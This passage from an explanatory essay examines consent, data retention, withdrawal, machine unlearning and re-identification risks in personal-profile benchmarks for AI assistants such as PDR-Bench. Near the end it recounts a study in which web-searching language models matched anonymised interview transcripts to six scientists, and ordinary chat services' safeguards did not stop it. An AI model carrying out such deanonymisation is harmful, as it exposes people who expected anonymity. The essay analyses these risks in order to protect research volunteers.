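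This is a reasonable use of a public benchmark, and changing one fact at a time is a good way to measure its influence. But strangers wrote in a real person's voice and deliberately made some of the statements false. The volunteers' original consent had to cover this, because researchers who download an anonymised profile aren't supposed to be able to identify the volunteer and ask for permission. Liang and colleagues told volunteers about the "public release format", but the wording hasn't been published, so readers can't tell whether it prepared volunteers for strangers changing facts about them.

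### Broad, tiered and dynamic consent

Medical researchers faced a similar problem with biobanks, which store blood and tissue for studies that nobody has planned yet. They developed several kinds of consent that would also work for profiles.

Under broad consent, a volunteer agrees once to a general range of future research. This is inexpensive and flexible, but the volunteer can't understand a use that nobody has thought of yet. Biobanks usually address this by having a committee check each new project. A profile on an open website can be used just as broadly, but no committee checks each use.

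Tiered consent lets volunteers accept or refuse each use separately. This respects their preferences, but makes the form longer and leaves gaps in the data. The gaps may not be random. If older volunteers withhold their medical history more often than younger ones, the benchmark will be worse at testing health advice for older people.

With dynamic consent, researchers stay in touch with volunteers, usually through a website where volunteers can see new uses of their profiles and change their choices. This suits projects that last for years. But the team has to keep contact details that link each profile to a name, volunteers may tire of the messages, and changing a choice doesn't affect copies that others already have.

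In the Clemson survey, participants were more willing to join a study that promised to tell them about later uses of their data than one that would never consult them again. The chance to opt in or out made no significant further difference on average. Alzughbi and colleagues suggest that people want to be informed more than they want control. However, the type of consent significantly affected willingness only when researchers would keep the data indefinitely, and a published profile may well last that long. When the data would remain identifiable, people felt more comfortable if they could opt out.

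### A tiered form for one volunteer

Suppose that the 61-year-old vet from Leeds with the Alaskan malamute volunteers for a benchmark like PDR-Bench. A short form could look like this:

| Permission | What the form says | The vet's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collection | We will store your answers for three years. Two named researchers can read them. We will keep your name in a separate file. You can leave any question blank. | Yes, except debts and medical history |
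| Testing | We will send your profile, without your name, to the ten AI services listed overleaf. They may keep copies for the periods shown there. | Yes |
| Training | We would like to use your profile to train a model. The model might later reveal details about you, and deleting your profile would not remove what the model had learned. | No |
| Publication | We would like to give an edited profile to researchers who sign an agreement. People who know you may still recognise you. You will see the edited version first. | Yes, if I approve the final text |
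| Reuse | Those researchers may want to study other questions, or change facts about you to see how an assistant reacts. | Ask me each time |

A blank answer counts as a refusal, and the vet receives the same payment whatever the answers. Two questions at the end check the vet's understanding: "Could a client recognise you from the edited profile?" and "Can we be sure of deleting every copy that other researchers hold?" The correct answer is yes to the first and no to the second. If the vet gets either wrong, a researcher goes through the form with the vet again.

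The last two rows depend on each other. The team couldn't honour "Ask me each time" if it put the profile on an open website, so the form offers only controlled access. A team that intends to publish openly should say so and combine the two rows, because it can't honestly offer them as separate choices.

The vet's answers also limit what the profile can test. Without the debts, it is less useful for testing financial advice, and the team may have to find another volunteer for those tasks. The edited text shown to the vet may read "an animal-health professional in northern England with a large dog", which is safer but tests personalisation less rigorously.

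### What published studies report

Few benchmark papers describe consent in this much detail, and they vary widely in what they counted as agreement. Balepur and colleagues hired researchers through Upwork, a website for freelance work, and attached a participation agreement to the job offer. The offer stated that accepting it also meant implicitly accepting the agreement. For PersTurnBench, as the previous section described, people consented by registering and completing the tasks. Liang and colleagues say that they collected profiles "under informed consent", but do not say whether anyone signed anything.

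It is often unclear what people agreed to. The Upwork agreement details what data the organisation may collect and how it may use them. But the organisation uses the same agreement for all its annotation projects on the site, so it may contain little about the particular risks of inferring a profile. The job description covered the task and the kind of data involved.

The recruitment notice for PersTurnBench described the study as an online experiment on satisfaction with AI conversations and said that the data could be used for "research and analysis", which covers almost anything. Wang and colleagues used the same collection of conversations for a paper in 2025 and then for the public benchmark. Both uses are research, and participants may have been happy with both, but they would not necessarily have expected from the notice that their conversations would become a lasting test for other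 companies' models.

*Conf-Profile* (2025) gives an even shorter assurance, saying that ProfileBench, its benchmark built from a large video platform, includes "only user-authorized data". The benchmark combines key phrases from the videos that people watched, searched for or posted with details such as age and region. For evaluation, 1,000 users confirmed their demographic details in a questionnaire. "User-authorized" could mean that each person specifically agreed to take part, or that a clause in the platform's terms allowed research. Filling in a questionnaire about your age doesn't mean that you agreed to let researchers combine it with your viewing history.

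Independent review can make up for some of these gaps, because a reviewer sees the form even if readers don't. An internal review board at Balepur's organisation approved the interviews. Members of Wang and colleagues' own laboratory reviewed their protocol; they may know the work well but may also want it to go ahead. Liang and colleagues report an internal review of compliance, privacy and safety, as well as ethical approval "within our institution". They come from several institutions, including Zhejiang University and the phone maker OPPO, so readers can't tell whether a university ethics board or a company department gave the approval.

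A team that publishes only a short ethics statement may still have treated its volunteers carefully. Conference papers have little room, and the team may have a careful consent form that it never published. Readers could answer most of these questions if the team included the blank form in an appendix, which would take almost no effort.

Researchers can also design a study so that they never receive the profile. Volunteers sign a form that an ethics board has approved, export their own records and run the assistant offline on their own laptops. They send back only their questions and their ratings of the answers, after removing anything they want to keep private. They can therefore decide whether to share each item after seeing what the assistant does with their data. However, the researchers can't check the ratings against the records or publish the records. The design works well for evaluating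 one system but can't produce a public benchmark like PDR-Bench.

### Payment and pressure

The case for paying volunteers is that they give up their time and private information, while the researchers and companies that benefit are usually paid for their work. Unpaid studies also favour people who can afford to work for free, which makes the test population less varied. Liang and colleagues say they compensated their annotators and evaluators fairly, but they don't mention any payment to the people whose lives the profiles describe.

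The main objection to payment is that the same sum puts more pressure on the poor. A well-paid lawyer may see £50 as a small thank-you, but someone behind on the rent may disclose an illness they would rather keep private because they need the money. *The Belmont Report* warns that a normally acceptable inducement can become undue influence when a person is especially vulnerable.

Supporters of payment can reply that removing the money takes an option away from someone who is behind on the rent, and assumes that people on low incomes can't judge a risk for themselves. This seems right, but it supports paying people for their time, not for how much they reveal. A volunteer who leaves the health section blank or stops halfway should still be paid for the time they spent.

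Some of the studies came close to this. Alzughbi and colleagues paid $4.50 to all 196 people they recruited, including those whose answers they later discarded as careless. Balepur and colleagues paid candidates for the hours they spent on the screening form and interview, whether or not they went on to further work. Wang and colleagues paid for each completed conversation, about 130 to 160 yuan in total for the average participant. They withheld payment for extremely short or nonsensical conversations but didn't penalise low ratings. Payment per conversation gives people a reason to finish one that has become uncomfortable, which would matter more for a conversation about debt than for one about recipes.

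None of these studies shows how much payment changes people's decisions. Alzughbi and colleagues varied seven features of their hypothetical studies, but not payment.

An offer of work can put pressure on people to consent even when the pay is fair. The Upwork advertisement offered $30 to $40 an hour for up to 30 hours a week, over one to three months, and the interview was part of the selection process. A freelancer who hoped for that contract had a reason not to question the attached agreement. But the information was not very sensitive. Participants supplied research papers and questions, and they used a new email account under any name except their own.

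The pressure is greater when an employer or lecturer does the recruiting. A student may worry that refusing will annoy the person who marks their work, even if the form says that it won't matter. The usual remedy is to have someone else recruit, and to prevent anyone with power over the people asked from learning who refused. PersTurnBench's participants were disproportionately students, but it recruited through public notices and social media posts, which put less pressure on them than a request from their own lecturer would have. Liang and colleagues don't say how they found their 25 volunteers, so some may have been colleagues or students of the team.

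### Relatives, friends and strangers

A profile nearly always describes people who didn't agree to be in it, such as the supply-chain manager's young daughter in the marathon example or the relatives Garimella found in donated chat histories.

PDR-Bench's simulated records may also contain information about real strangers, because annotators could take screenshots from sites such as Twitter, Instagram and Reddit. A genuine post contains someone else's words, and possibly their name and face, which remain in the record even if the volunteer's name is removed.

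Requiring consent from everyone a volunteer mentions would be unreasonable. People often talk about their families when they ask for advice, and a training plan that ignored the manager's daughter would be worse for both of them. Asking every friend in a chat history for consent would also reveal that the volunteer had joined a study, which the volunteer might want to keep private.

Using a detail to advise one person is different from publishing it. Personalised advice usually requires knowing a relative's role in the volunteer's life, but seldom their identity. "A school-age child" is enough for planning family runs, and "supports a student for two more years" is enough for a savings plan. Researchers can replace identifying details with descriptions like these before storing the profile, and can delete chat partners' messages or summarise them briefly. Where a detail is sensitive and mainly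 about another adult, such as a husband's depression, the team should get that person's agreement or leave it out, because the volunteer can't consent on their behalf.

A parent can normally give permission for a young child to take part in research, but a parent who is being paid for their own profile may not think of sharing it as a decision about the child. Asking about the child separately would at least make the parent consider that decision.

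### Users whose chats train models by default

Most people whose conversations help to train AI never volunteered for a study. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined the privacy policies of six US developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. The policies often left out essential information, so even a careful reader would find it hard to know what they had accepted.

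In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would start training on chats from personal accounts unless users opted out, and would keep those chats for up to five years instead of 30 days. OpenAI offered a similar opt-out for personal ChatGPT accounts. Both companies generally excluded business customers' data from training by default, so a person's protection depended partly on who paid for the account.

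When a company makes training the default, it treats silence as agreement, even though many users don't know there is anything to object to. The setting gives informed users a real choice, but leaving it unchanged isn't good evidence of informed consent. Companies can argue that users receive a useful service, that better models benefit everyone, and that anyone who objects can change the setting. The Clemson results give this some support, since people didn't mind training when a study described it to them, but those participants read a description and then made a choice. The opt-in programme behind UXBench Pro at least required users to act before the researchers could use their conversations.

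Because of these defaults, a researcher who tests a profile by pasting it into a personal account may be handing it over for training, even if the volunteer refused permission for that. Before collecting any profiles, the team should check the terms of every service it plans to use and put what it finds on the consent form.

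## Where does a profile go, and can it be taken back?

A volunteer who has second thoughts will probably want every copy of the profile deleted, but how many can be deleted depends on where the profile has gone. In PDR-Bench, each profile went from the volunteer to the research team, then to annotators, the assistants under test and the judge model. An edited version went into a public repository. Other researchers have since taken material from that repository, and one team has used it to train a model.

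### The team and its annotators

The team's six annotators worked from the personas and exported a separate database file from the phone app for each volunteer. The team therefore held at least two descriptions of each person before any testing began.

At this stage, a volunteer can withdraw completely. The team can delete the persona, the database and any backups, and have the annotators delete their copies. The team would lose little, since one volunteer accounts for about ten of the 250 questions, and simulated records for a replacement would come to about $240 at the annotators' average cost.

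Destroying the list that links names to user numbers helps protect privacy, but the team may then not know which profile to delete if a volunteer withdraws. The volunteer could point it out, though someone who knew them well could perhaps do the same.

### What testing sends out

Testing sends the persona to outside companies. The settings that Liang and colleagues published show whose models and services they used:

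| Company | What its models or services handled |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Personas and contexts for O3 and GPT-4.1, and for three open-source agents running on GPT-5-Mini; personas for the GPT-5 judge; finished reports for fact-checking |
| Google | Personas and contexts for two Gemini systems; personas for a trial of Gemini as judge |
| Anthropic | Personas and contexts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet; personas for a trial of Claude as judge |
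| Perplexity | Personas and contexts for two systems |
| Serper and Jina | Web searches and page requests from the open-source agents |

All three open-source agents under test relied on an OpenAI model, so running their code on your own computer may not keep a profile private. Counting these three, half of the ten systems used OpenAI's models.

The main experiments used 150 questions, an average of six per volunteer. With ten systems, that makes about 60 requests containing the average volunteer's persona and another 60 containing the context. The judge also needs the persona to write its criteria and to mark each report, even one written without information about the user. Marking every report once would add about 180 requests per volunteer.

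Some of the profile can also reach search companies. *Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding* (Yoon and Lee, 2026) includes searches that OAgents made for a volunteer, "User 9", who wanted to build a personal brand online. Given the original request, the agent searched for general guidance from YouTube and Meta. After a program added personal details to the request, such as a preference for picture carousels and a wish to avoid medical advice, the agent searched for the rules on health content at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, and for well-known works on behavioural science. These searches wouldn't identify anyone, but a search about a rare illness in a small town might.

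Liang and colleagues don't say how long any of these companies kept the data, whether the team used consumer accounts or developer access, or whether it went through an intermediary that kept its own logs. They promise anonymisation "prior to release" but don't make clear what the personas contained during testing. The tests didn't need real names, so the team may well have removed them earlier.

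### How long a company keeps a test

A volunteer can't directly withdraw a profile from a company's logs, and the company wouldn't know whose profile it was, so the volunteer depends on the company's deletion schedule. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), OpenAI normally keeps inputs and outputs from developer access in its logs for 30 days, then removes them. Business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement can use a service that never logs inputs or outputs.

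A court can override this schedule. In 2025 the *New York Times* and other plaintiffs suing OpenAI obtained an order that made the company keep consumer chats and developer data indefinitely, including chats that users had deleted. The order didn't affect zero-retention customers. OpenAI's obligation to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, but the company still holds some data from April to September of that year. Only a small legal and security team can see it.

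GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and the PDR-Bench paper first appeared in late September, so the team probably did much of its judging while the order was in force. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI kept any of the personas. If it did, a volunteer who withdrew that autumn couldn't have had their persona deleted on schedule, even if the researchers were willing.

Consumer accounts carried the further risk of court-ordered disclosure. In November 2025, OpenAI said it would comply with an order to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations while it continued to appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The conversations were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. The order did not cover developer access or business accounts, so a researcher who had tested a profile through either of those, instead of a personal account,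 would have avoided this risk.

### After publication

Liang and colleagues put the benchmark on GitHub, a website for sharing code and data. They also submitted part of their evaluation data to their conference's peer-review site. If a volunteer withdraws now, the team can delete the profile from both places and release a new version without it. That stops most new downloads of the profile. But a GitHub repository normally keeps its earlier versions unless the owner rewrites the history, and even then, separate copies may remain in other people's accounts.

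Other researchers also have a reason to keep the old version. If the benchmark shrinks from 250 questions to 240, new scores are no longer strictly comparable with published ones. Copies of withdrawn datasets can also remain in circulation. For example, Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about ten million photographs of faces, in 2019, but people continued to share copies.

The team can ask people to delete their copies, but it doesn't have a list of everyone who downloaded the files. It can post a notice and write to researchers whose papers mention the benchmark. Those papers include the study described in the previous section, which changed facts in the volunteers' messages, and *IntentRL* (2026), which used PDR-Bench to test a system that asks users clarifying questions before the research begins. Each new study can also send the personas to outside companies again, because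 the judge model needs them as input. Even a team that agrees to delete its files can't remove details it has already printed in a paper.

Yoon and Lee used PDR-Bench for training as well as testing. Their system, G-STEER, rewrites a user's request before a research agent receives it. It can look up facts about the user in a memory store, ask the user a question, or stop and write the improved request. Yoon and Lee used 150 of the benchmark's questions, covering all 25 volunteers, with 105 for training and 45 for testing.

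GPT-5.4 read each request and the benchmark's criteria for a personalised answer, and extracted the personal information that would change the research. The 105 training questions yielded 916 such items. Another model turned these items into simulated exchanges in which G-STEER had to find, request or do without each one. This produced 184,324 training examples, about 1,750 per original question.

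Deleting a volunteer's persona from GitHub would not affect these examples. The examples also mix facts with invented details, because a language model played the user in the exchanges. A volunteer who read them might recognise some details and find others wrong, but would have no obvious way to correct the errors.

Yoon and Lee could still honour a volunteer's withdrawal with reasonable effort. They trained a small add-on for Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, so they could discard the add-on, remove the examples based on that volunteer and train a new one. A company that had used the profile to train a large general-purpose model would find this much harder.

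### Removing a profile from a trained model

Each training example slightly changes a large number of a model's weights, and millions of other examples change the same weights. The influence of one profile is therefore spread through the model, so a developer cannot delete it like a file. Even so, models memorise some of their training text and can reproduce it, especially text that occurred many times. Nobody has shown that a model has memorised a PDR-Bench persona, but turning one question into hundreds of similar examples makes memorisation more likely.

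The most reliable remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the profile. This can cost many millions of dollars for a large commercial model, and a developer is unlikely to spend that much on one volunteer.

Machine unlearning is an attempt to get the same result more cheaply. The aim is a model that behaves as if it had never encountered the unwanted data. In one simple method, the developer continues training, but adjusts the weights θ to make this quantity as small as possible:

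L_keep(θ) − λ L_forget(θ)

L_keep is the model's prediction error on material it should retain, and L_forget is its error on the profile. Because L_forget is subtracted, training increases the error on the profile, while the L_keep term protects the model's other abilities. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. The profile remains if λ is too low, and the model gets worse at other things if it is too high.

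It is hard to tell whether the information has gone. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) argues that good scores on standard tests are not enough, because a model can pass them and still reveal the information when someone rephrases the question or asks it to play a role. For example, it might give no answer to "Which vet in Leeds has an Alaskan malamute?" but reveal the vet's debts when asked to write a story about the same person.

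*REMIND* (2025) points out that many evaluations check only the exact items the developer tried to remove, so they may miss traces in text with a similar meaning. Its method looks for those traces by testing variations of the original items. This matters especially for profiles, because "has a large mortgage" and "owes the bank £300,000 on the house" reveal much the same thing.

Models can also recover information that seems to have been removed. In a relearning test, researchers give the model a small part of the removed material, either through further training or in the prompt. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often quickly recover a significant portion of the rest. A volunteer's colleague or former partner already knows a few facts about the volunteer, and those may be enough to recover more in the same way.

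According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), existing unlearning methods mainly alter the dominant components of a model's internal representations, and further training easily reverses those changes. A new method that targets the minor components made the removed knowledge much harder to recover. But two of the three datasets in the experiments concern dangerous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, so the results may not carry over to scattered facts about one person.

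Developers are also getting better at detecting when unlearning has failed. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) measured the knowledge left inside models of up to 7 billion parameters, and found that attacks succeeded more often where more remained. A high reading gives a developer reason to try again. A low reading is weaker evidence of success, since it can't rule out an attack that nobody has thought of. For now, a team can offer unlearning as a way to reduce the risk, but shouldn't call it deletion.

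### Is it enough to withdraw before publication?

Since published copies are hard to recall, a team might let volunteers withdraw only until the day of publication. This is reasonable if the consent form says so plainly. A benchmark is useful because everyone gets the same questions, and later withdrawals would change them. Volunteers can also understand a date more easily than a vague right to withdraw at any time, which may lead them to believe that the team can retrieve every copy. A clear deadline gives them a reason to read the edited profile carefully while they can still stop its release.

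One objection to a withdrawal deadline is that volunteers learn most about the risks after it has passed. Someone may be content with a published profile until they go through a divorce, take a job in the public eye or find that strangers have rewritten facts about them for an experiment. Late withdrawal can still prevent future downloads and keep the profile out of the next version, although it does not remove copies already made.

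PDR-Bench's personas went to outside companies during testing, before the benchmark was public, so a volunteer who withdrew the day before publication would have been too late to stop this sharing. It would be better to have a waiting period before testing, when the team can still delete everything, followed by a continuing duty to remove what it still controls. The promise that PDR-Bench's volunteers could withdraw without consequence may mean only that nobody would penalise them for leaving. Liang and colleagues don't explain what would happen to a profile after its release.

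### Exposures in 2026

Even a team that honours every withdrawal can lose control of a profile by accident or theft. In late July 2026, Reddit users found that a particular Google search brought up a long list of conversations with Claude. Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*, relayed reports that some contained names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. No count has been published for Claude, but a nearly identical problem had earlier exposed almost 100,000 ChatGPT conversations.

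The search found only conversations for which users had pressed "share", which creates a copy at its own web address. Nobody had broken into Anthropic's systems. Anthropic said that it doesn't give search engines lists of these addresses, and that people who share a conversation make it public. The search soon stopped working, but many of the links still worked for anyone who already had them. The incident is not evidence that ordinary private chats or tests through developer access are exposed. A research profile could be exposed this way if a researcher pasted it into a chat and sent a colleague the link.

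The theft at Mercor is closer to the situation of paid volunteers. Mercor recruits people to provide feedback for training AI, and its clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It confirmed a major breach in early April 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). In its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), dated 25 June, Mercor told the people affected that an intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded personal information. It offered them two years of free credit monitoring.

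The full scale of the theft is uncertain, and the notice doesn't give the number of people affected. *AI Startup Mercor, Which Works With Open AI and Anthropic* (Alger, 2026) put the theft's reported size at four terabytes, allegedly including videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. By 22 April, Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits, according to *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026).

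None of these reports mentions a research benchmark, and a small university team is a less tempting target than a company worth $10 billion. Mercor also had reasons to hold information that a benchmark doesn't need. But the intruder got in through LiteLLM, widely used open-source software that connects applications to AI services, after someone inserted malicious code into it. A team that sends profiles to several companies' models might well use the same sort of tool. If the team had already deleted the original forms and the list of names, an intruder would find much less to steal.

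## Does removing names make a profile anonymous?

Removing names usually doesn't make a profile anonymous. It prevents a stranger from reading the volunteer's name in the profile, but the remaining details may fit only one person. Anyone who finds the same details beside a name, for instance on a professional networking site, can then identify the volunteer. A colleague may recognise the volunteer from the profile alone.

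A volunteer's risk of being identified depends on how many other people fit the profile and on whether an outside source links its details to a name.

### How ordinary details combine

Here is an invented example. A volunteer lives in a city of 10 million people, and the profile gives their exact age, gender, occupation and home town. Suppose that 1 resident in 60 is that age, 1 in 2 is that gender, 1 in 500 does that job and 1 in 300 comes from that town. Suppose also that these details are independent, which means that knowing one of them doesn't change the odds of another. The expected number of matches is then

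10,000,000 × 1/60 × 1/2 × 1/500 × 1/300 ≈ 0.6

A more cautious team could give a ten-year age band, a job sector and a province instead. The table shows how many people still fit the profile after each detail.

| Detail | Exact profile | People left | Vaguer profile | People left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age | Exact age, 1 in 60 | 166,667 | Ten-year band, 1 in 6 | 1,666,667 |
| Gender | 1 in 2 | 83,333 | 1 in 2 | 833,333 |
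| Work | Occupation, 1 in 500 | 167 | Job sector, 1 in 20 | 41,667 |
| Origin | Home town, 1 in 300 | 0.6 | Province, 1 in 30 | 1,389 |

The volunteer fits the profile, so 0.6 is the expected number of other residents who fit it. If a share p of a population of n people fits, the chance that the volunteer is the only one is (1 − p)^(n − 1), which is 57% for the exact profile. Someone who found every resident who fitted and picked one at random would identify the volunteer about 77% of the time, because often no one else would fit. With the vaguer profile, they would be right less than once in a thousand tries.

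Extra details can undo the protection gained by making a profile vaguer. If the vaguer profile also mentions an illness that affects 1 person in 200, the number of possible people falls from about 1,400 to about seven. If it adds that the volunteer spends most weekends in a particular district, and 1 resident in 50 does the same, the expected number of matches drops to 0.14. The vaguer profile now reveals more than the exact one did. PDR-Bench's form includes questions about both medical history and frequent places.

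These calculations hold only if the person searching can check every detail. A stranger can often find someone's job and home town online but rarely their illnesses, so the medical history may not help a stranger identify the volunteer. It would help a relative or former colleague, who could then also learn about the volunteer's debts from the same profile.

Real details aren't independent, either. Most 67-year-olds are retired, so multiplying the shares for age and "retired" makes a retired 67-year-old look rarer than they are. It makes a 67-year-old apprentice look more common than they are. The shares also vary a lot between people. If the volunteer were a shop assistant, and 1 resident in 40 did that job, we would expect about seven others to fit the exact profile. If the volunteer were one of the city's 2,000 vets, the expected number of others would be about 0.06.

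### From hospital records to film ratings

In 1997 Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, found the medical records of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, in data that a state agency had released without names. The records still gave each patient's postcode, birth date and gender. The electoral roll for Cambridge, where Weld lived, listed the same details alongside names, and Sweeney bought a copy for $20. *k-anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) reports that six people on the roll had Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and Weld was the only one of those three who lived in his postcode area.

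Such a match was likely because there were far more possible combinations of gender, postcode and birth date than voters on the roll. Sweeney, in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, gives the figures as 365,000 combinations (two genders, five postcodes and a hundred years of birth dates) and 54,805 voters.

She also made estimates for the whole United States, which appear on the website of the Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project*. Postcode, gender and full birth date were probably enough to single out 87% of the population. The figure fell to 53% with town instead of postcode, and to 18% with county. Even 18% was about 45 million people, because a full birth date narrows the possibilities so much. PDR-Bench's form asks for age instead of birth date, so its volunteers are harder to single out from these three details alone.

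Some specialists in protecting published statistics objected that a match isn't proof, because a released dataset rarely covers everyone and the record may belong to somebody else with the same details. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) tested this objection in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* by building a statistical model that estimates how likely a match is to be correct. For Weld, it gave a 58% chance that he was the only person in the state with his details, and a 77% chance that Sweeney had the right man. The invented volunteer above is in almost the same position. If the hospital data had also recorded that Weld had five children, the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8%.

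The objection therefore holds for people with common details but not for many others. When the model was trained on only 1% of a population and gave someone a more than 95% chance of being unique, it was wrong about 5% to 7% of the time. Rocher and colleagues also estimated that 15 demographic details would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. PDR-Bench's form has well over 15 fields. But a stranger would need another source with the same 15 details and a name to find someone, so the 99.98% figure doesn't mean that nearly everyone could be found.

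People's tastes can identify them, as demographic details can. Netflix published its customers' film ratings without their names for a public competition, and in 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that a handful of ratings could link a customer to a public profile on IMDb, a film website. Few people have seen and liked the same eight films. PDR-Bench's form asks for favourite books, films, singers and actors.

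The places a person often visits are at least as revealing. In mobile phone records, four points, each giving a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of people. A profile that names a volunteer's gym and usual supermarket without times is less precise, but people who know the volunteer will see them there.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* argues that Sweeney's work shouldn't be used to condemn de-identification. That is fair for statistical releases, which can often leave out birth dates and postcodes and still be useful. The Massachusetts agency included far more detail than it needed to. A profile for testing personalised advice is harder to anonymise, because the details that distinguish a volunteer are the ones the assistant is supposed to use.

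### Hiding in a group

Sweeney's remedy, defined in *k-Anonymity*, was k-anonymity. A release meets this standard if nobody can distinguish any person's information from that of at least k − 1 others in the release. In practice, the standard applies to details that an outsider might already know, such as age band, gender, job sector and region. If k is 5, every combination of these details in the release must appear in at least five records.

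K-anonymity can hide which record is someone's and still reveal their secret. Suppose a release contains five men in their sixties who work in animal health in northern England, and the 61-year-old vet from Leeds is one of them. Nobody can tell which of the five records is his. But if all five mention depression, anyone who knows he took part learns that he has had depression. Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues showed in *ℓ-diversity* that k-anonymity fails in this way when the sensitive details within a group vary too little.

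Outside knowledge can have the same effect in a more varied group. If four of the records mention depression and one mentions diabetes, a neighbour who knows that the vet isn't diabetic can work out that the vet's record mentions depression.

A more basic problem with long profiles is that few people match on everything. Rocher and colleagues note that k-anonymity is hard to achieve in modern data with many fields. PDR-Bench has only 25 volunteers, whom Liang and colleagues recruited for their variety. To make each profile match even one other on every detail an outsider might know, the team would have to delete most of what makes the benchmark useful.

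A small benchmark can fail to meet this standard without exposing anyone, though. A volunteer may be the only retired teacher among the 25, but China has many retired teachers. The risk of identification usually depends on how many people in the whole population fit the profile.

The exception is when someone knows that a particular person took part. A colleague who heard the vet mention the study at lunch has to choose from 25 people instead of 10 million. Gender and a ten-year age band alone would narrow the 25 to about two, using the shares from the invented city. A team that recruits among its own colleagues or students should expect many people to know that a particular person took part.

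### Does a bigger crowd protect people?

A method that identifies people well in a small test may fail on a large population, because it has more people to tell apart. Until recently, researchers could not reliably predict how quickly its accuracy would fall as the population grew. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) presents a formula that uses results from small crowds to forecast the share of people the same method would correctly identify in a larger one. For example, if a method correctly identifies 99% of people in a crowd of 100 and 80% in a crowd of 1,000, the formula predicts that it will identify only about 21% in a crowd of 10,000.

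Recognising authors by their writing style works well among a few hundred people but quickly gets worse as the group grows. By contrast, the formula predicts that one face recognition system could match a single photograph to the right person among everyone on Earth 62% of the time. The difference depends on how the identifying details are spread through the population, especially on how many people have rare ones.

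Rocher and colleagues checked their formula on crowds ten times larger than those in the original test. Its typical error was about 4 to 5 percentage points for methods that match recorded details, and about 10 points for methods based on machine learning, such as face recognition. Forecasts for the whole world involve far more people than any crowd they could check.

Their results also show that the invented city is only a rough guide. A popular rule of thumb measures identifying information in bits, where each bit halves the number of people who match the profile. By this rule, about 24 bits are enough to identify anyone in a country of 10 million, and the exact profile contains just over 24. But the rule assumes that every combination of details is equally common. Across 400 datasets, a method based on it made errors more than ten times as large as the new formula did.

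Location data is one kind of data that can identify someone even in a large group. *Expanding the attack surface* (2022) tested identification from records of where people went and what groceries they bought, and found that accuracy fell only slowly as the number of people grew.

Rocher and colleagues stress that a low average success rate at identifying people doesn't make a release safe. If a method identifies 5% of people, they are likely to be the ones with rare jobs, illnesses or families. In a group of 25 volunteers, 5% is about one person.

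### Six scientists out of 125

The matches with hospital records and film ratings relied on structured data. Interviews and chat histories used to have some protection because reading them closely and searching for their authors took hours. Language models that can search the web have removed much of that protection.

On 4 December 2025, Anthropic published transcripts of 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work. The participants were 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 from creative professions and 125 scientists. Anthropic (2025) says it recruited them through crowdworking websites and had an AI interviewer speak to each of them for about 10 to 15 minutes. The company removed some identifying details before publication.

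In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) tested whether the scientists could still be identified. A language model first found 24 transcripts in which the scientist mentioned at least one publication. A model with web search then looked for published work that fitted each description and rated how well it matched.

Seven of the 24 transcripts produced a match with the highest rating. Li compared each of them with the matching publication by hand and accepted six. In those six, the transcript and publication agreed on details such as methods, timelines and the make-up of the team. The seventh scientist's project was probably still under review, although the search had found earlier papers by mostly the same people. That scientist may become identifiable once the new paper comes out.

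Li's six matches are a quarter of the transcripts she tried and about 5% of the scientists. A match may not identify one person, since a paper with five authors only narrows the search to five people, but some of the matched works were theses, which have only one author. Li had no list of participants to check her matches against, so the count depends on her own careful reading.

Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Li got similar results by typing requests into ordinary chat services, without writing any code, and the services' safeguards didn't prevent it. The short time and low cost matter more than the success rate. Few people would spend a day trying to identify one stranger in a dataset, but someone might try to identify everyone in it at less than 50 cents each.

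The scientists had said things that could hurt them. Some admitted doubting their own technical skills, or described uses of AI that colleagues might see as cheating or laziness. Some criticised the people they worked with. Others may have described breaking a rule, such as by giving data to an outside AI service their institution hadn't approved, though Li calls this possibility more speculative. Someone who expected to stay anonymous could also be distressed just to learn that strangers can connect the interview to them.

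### What had the scientists agreed to?

Li wrote to Anthropic the day after the release. She suggested that it take down the transcripts, at least for a while, then explain the risk to participants and ask for their consent again.

Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the public release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described its removal of details as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It changed the dataset's description to make this consent clear, but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026. Northeastern University's *Anthropic's 'anonymous' interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* reports that a spokesperson later said that participants knew their answers would be public, and that Anthropic follows rigorous de-identification procedures in research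 where people expect anonymity.

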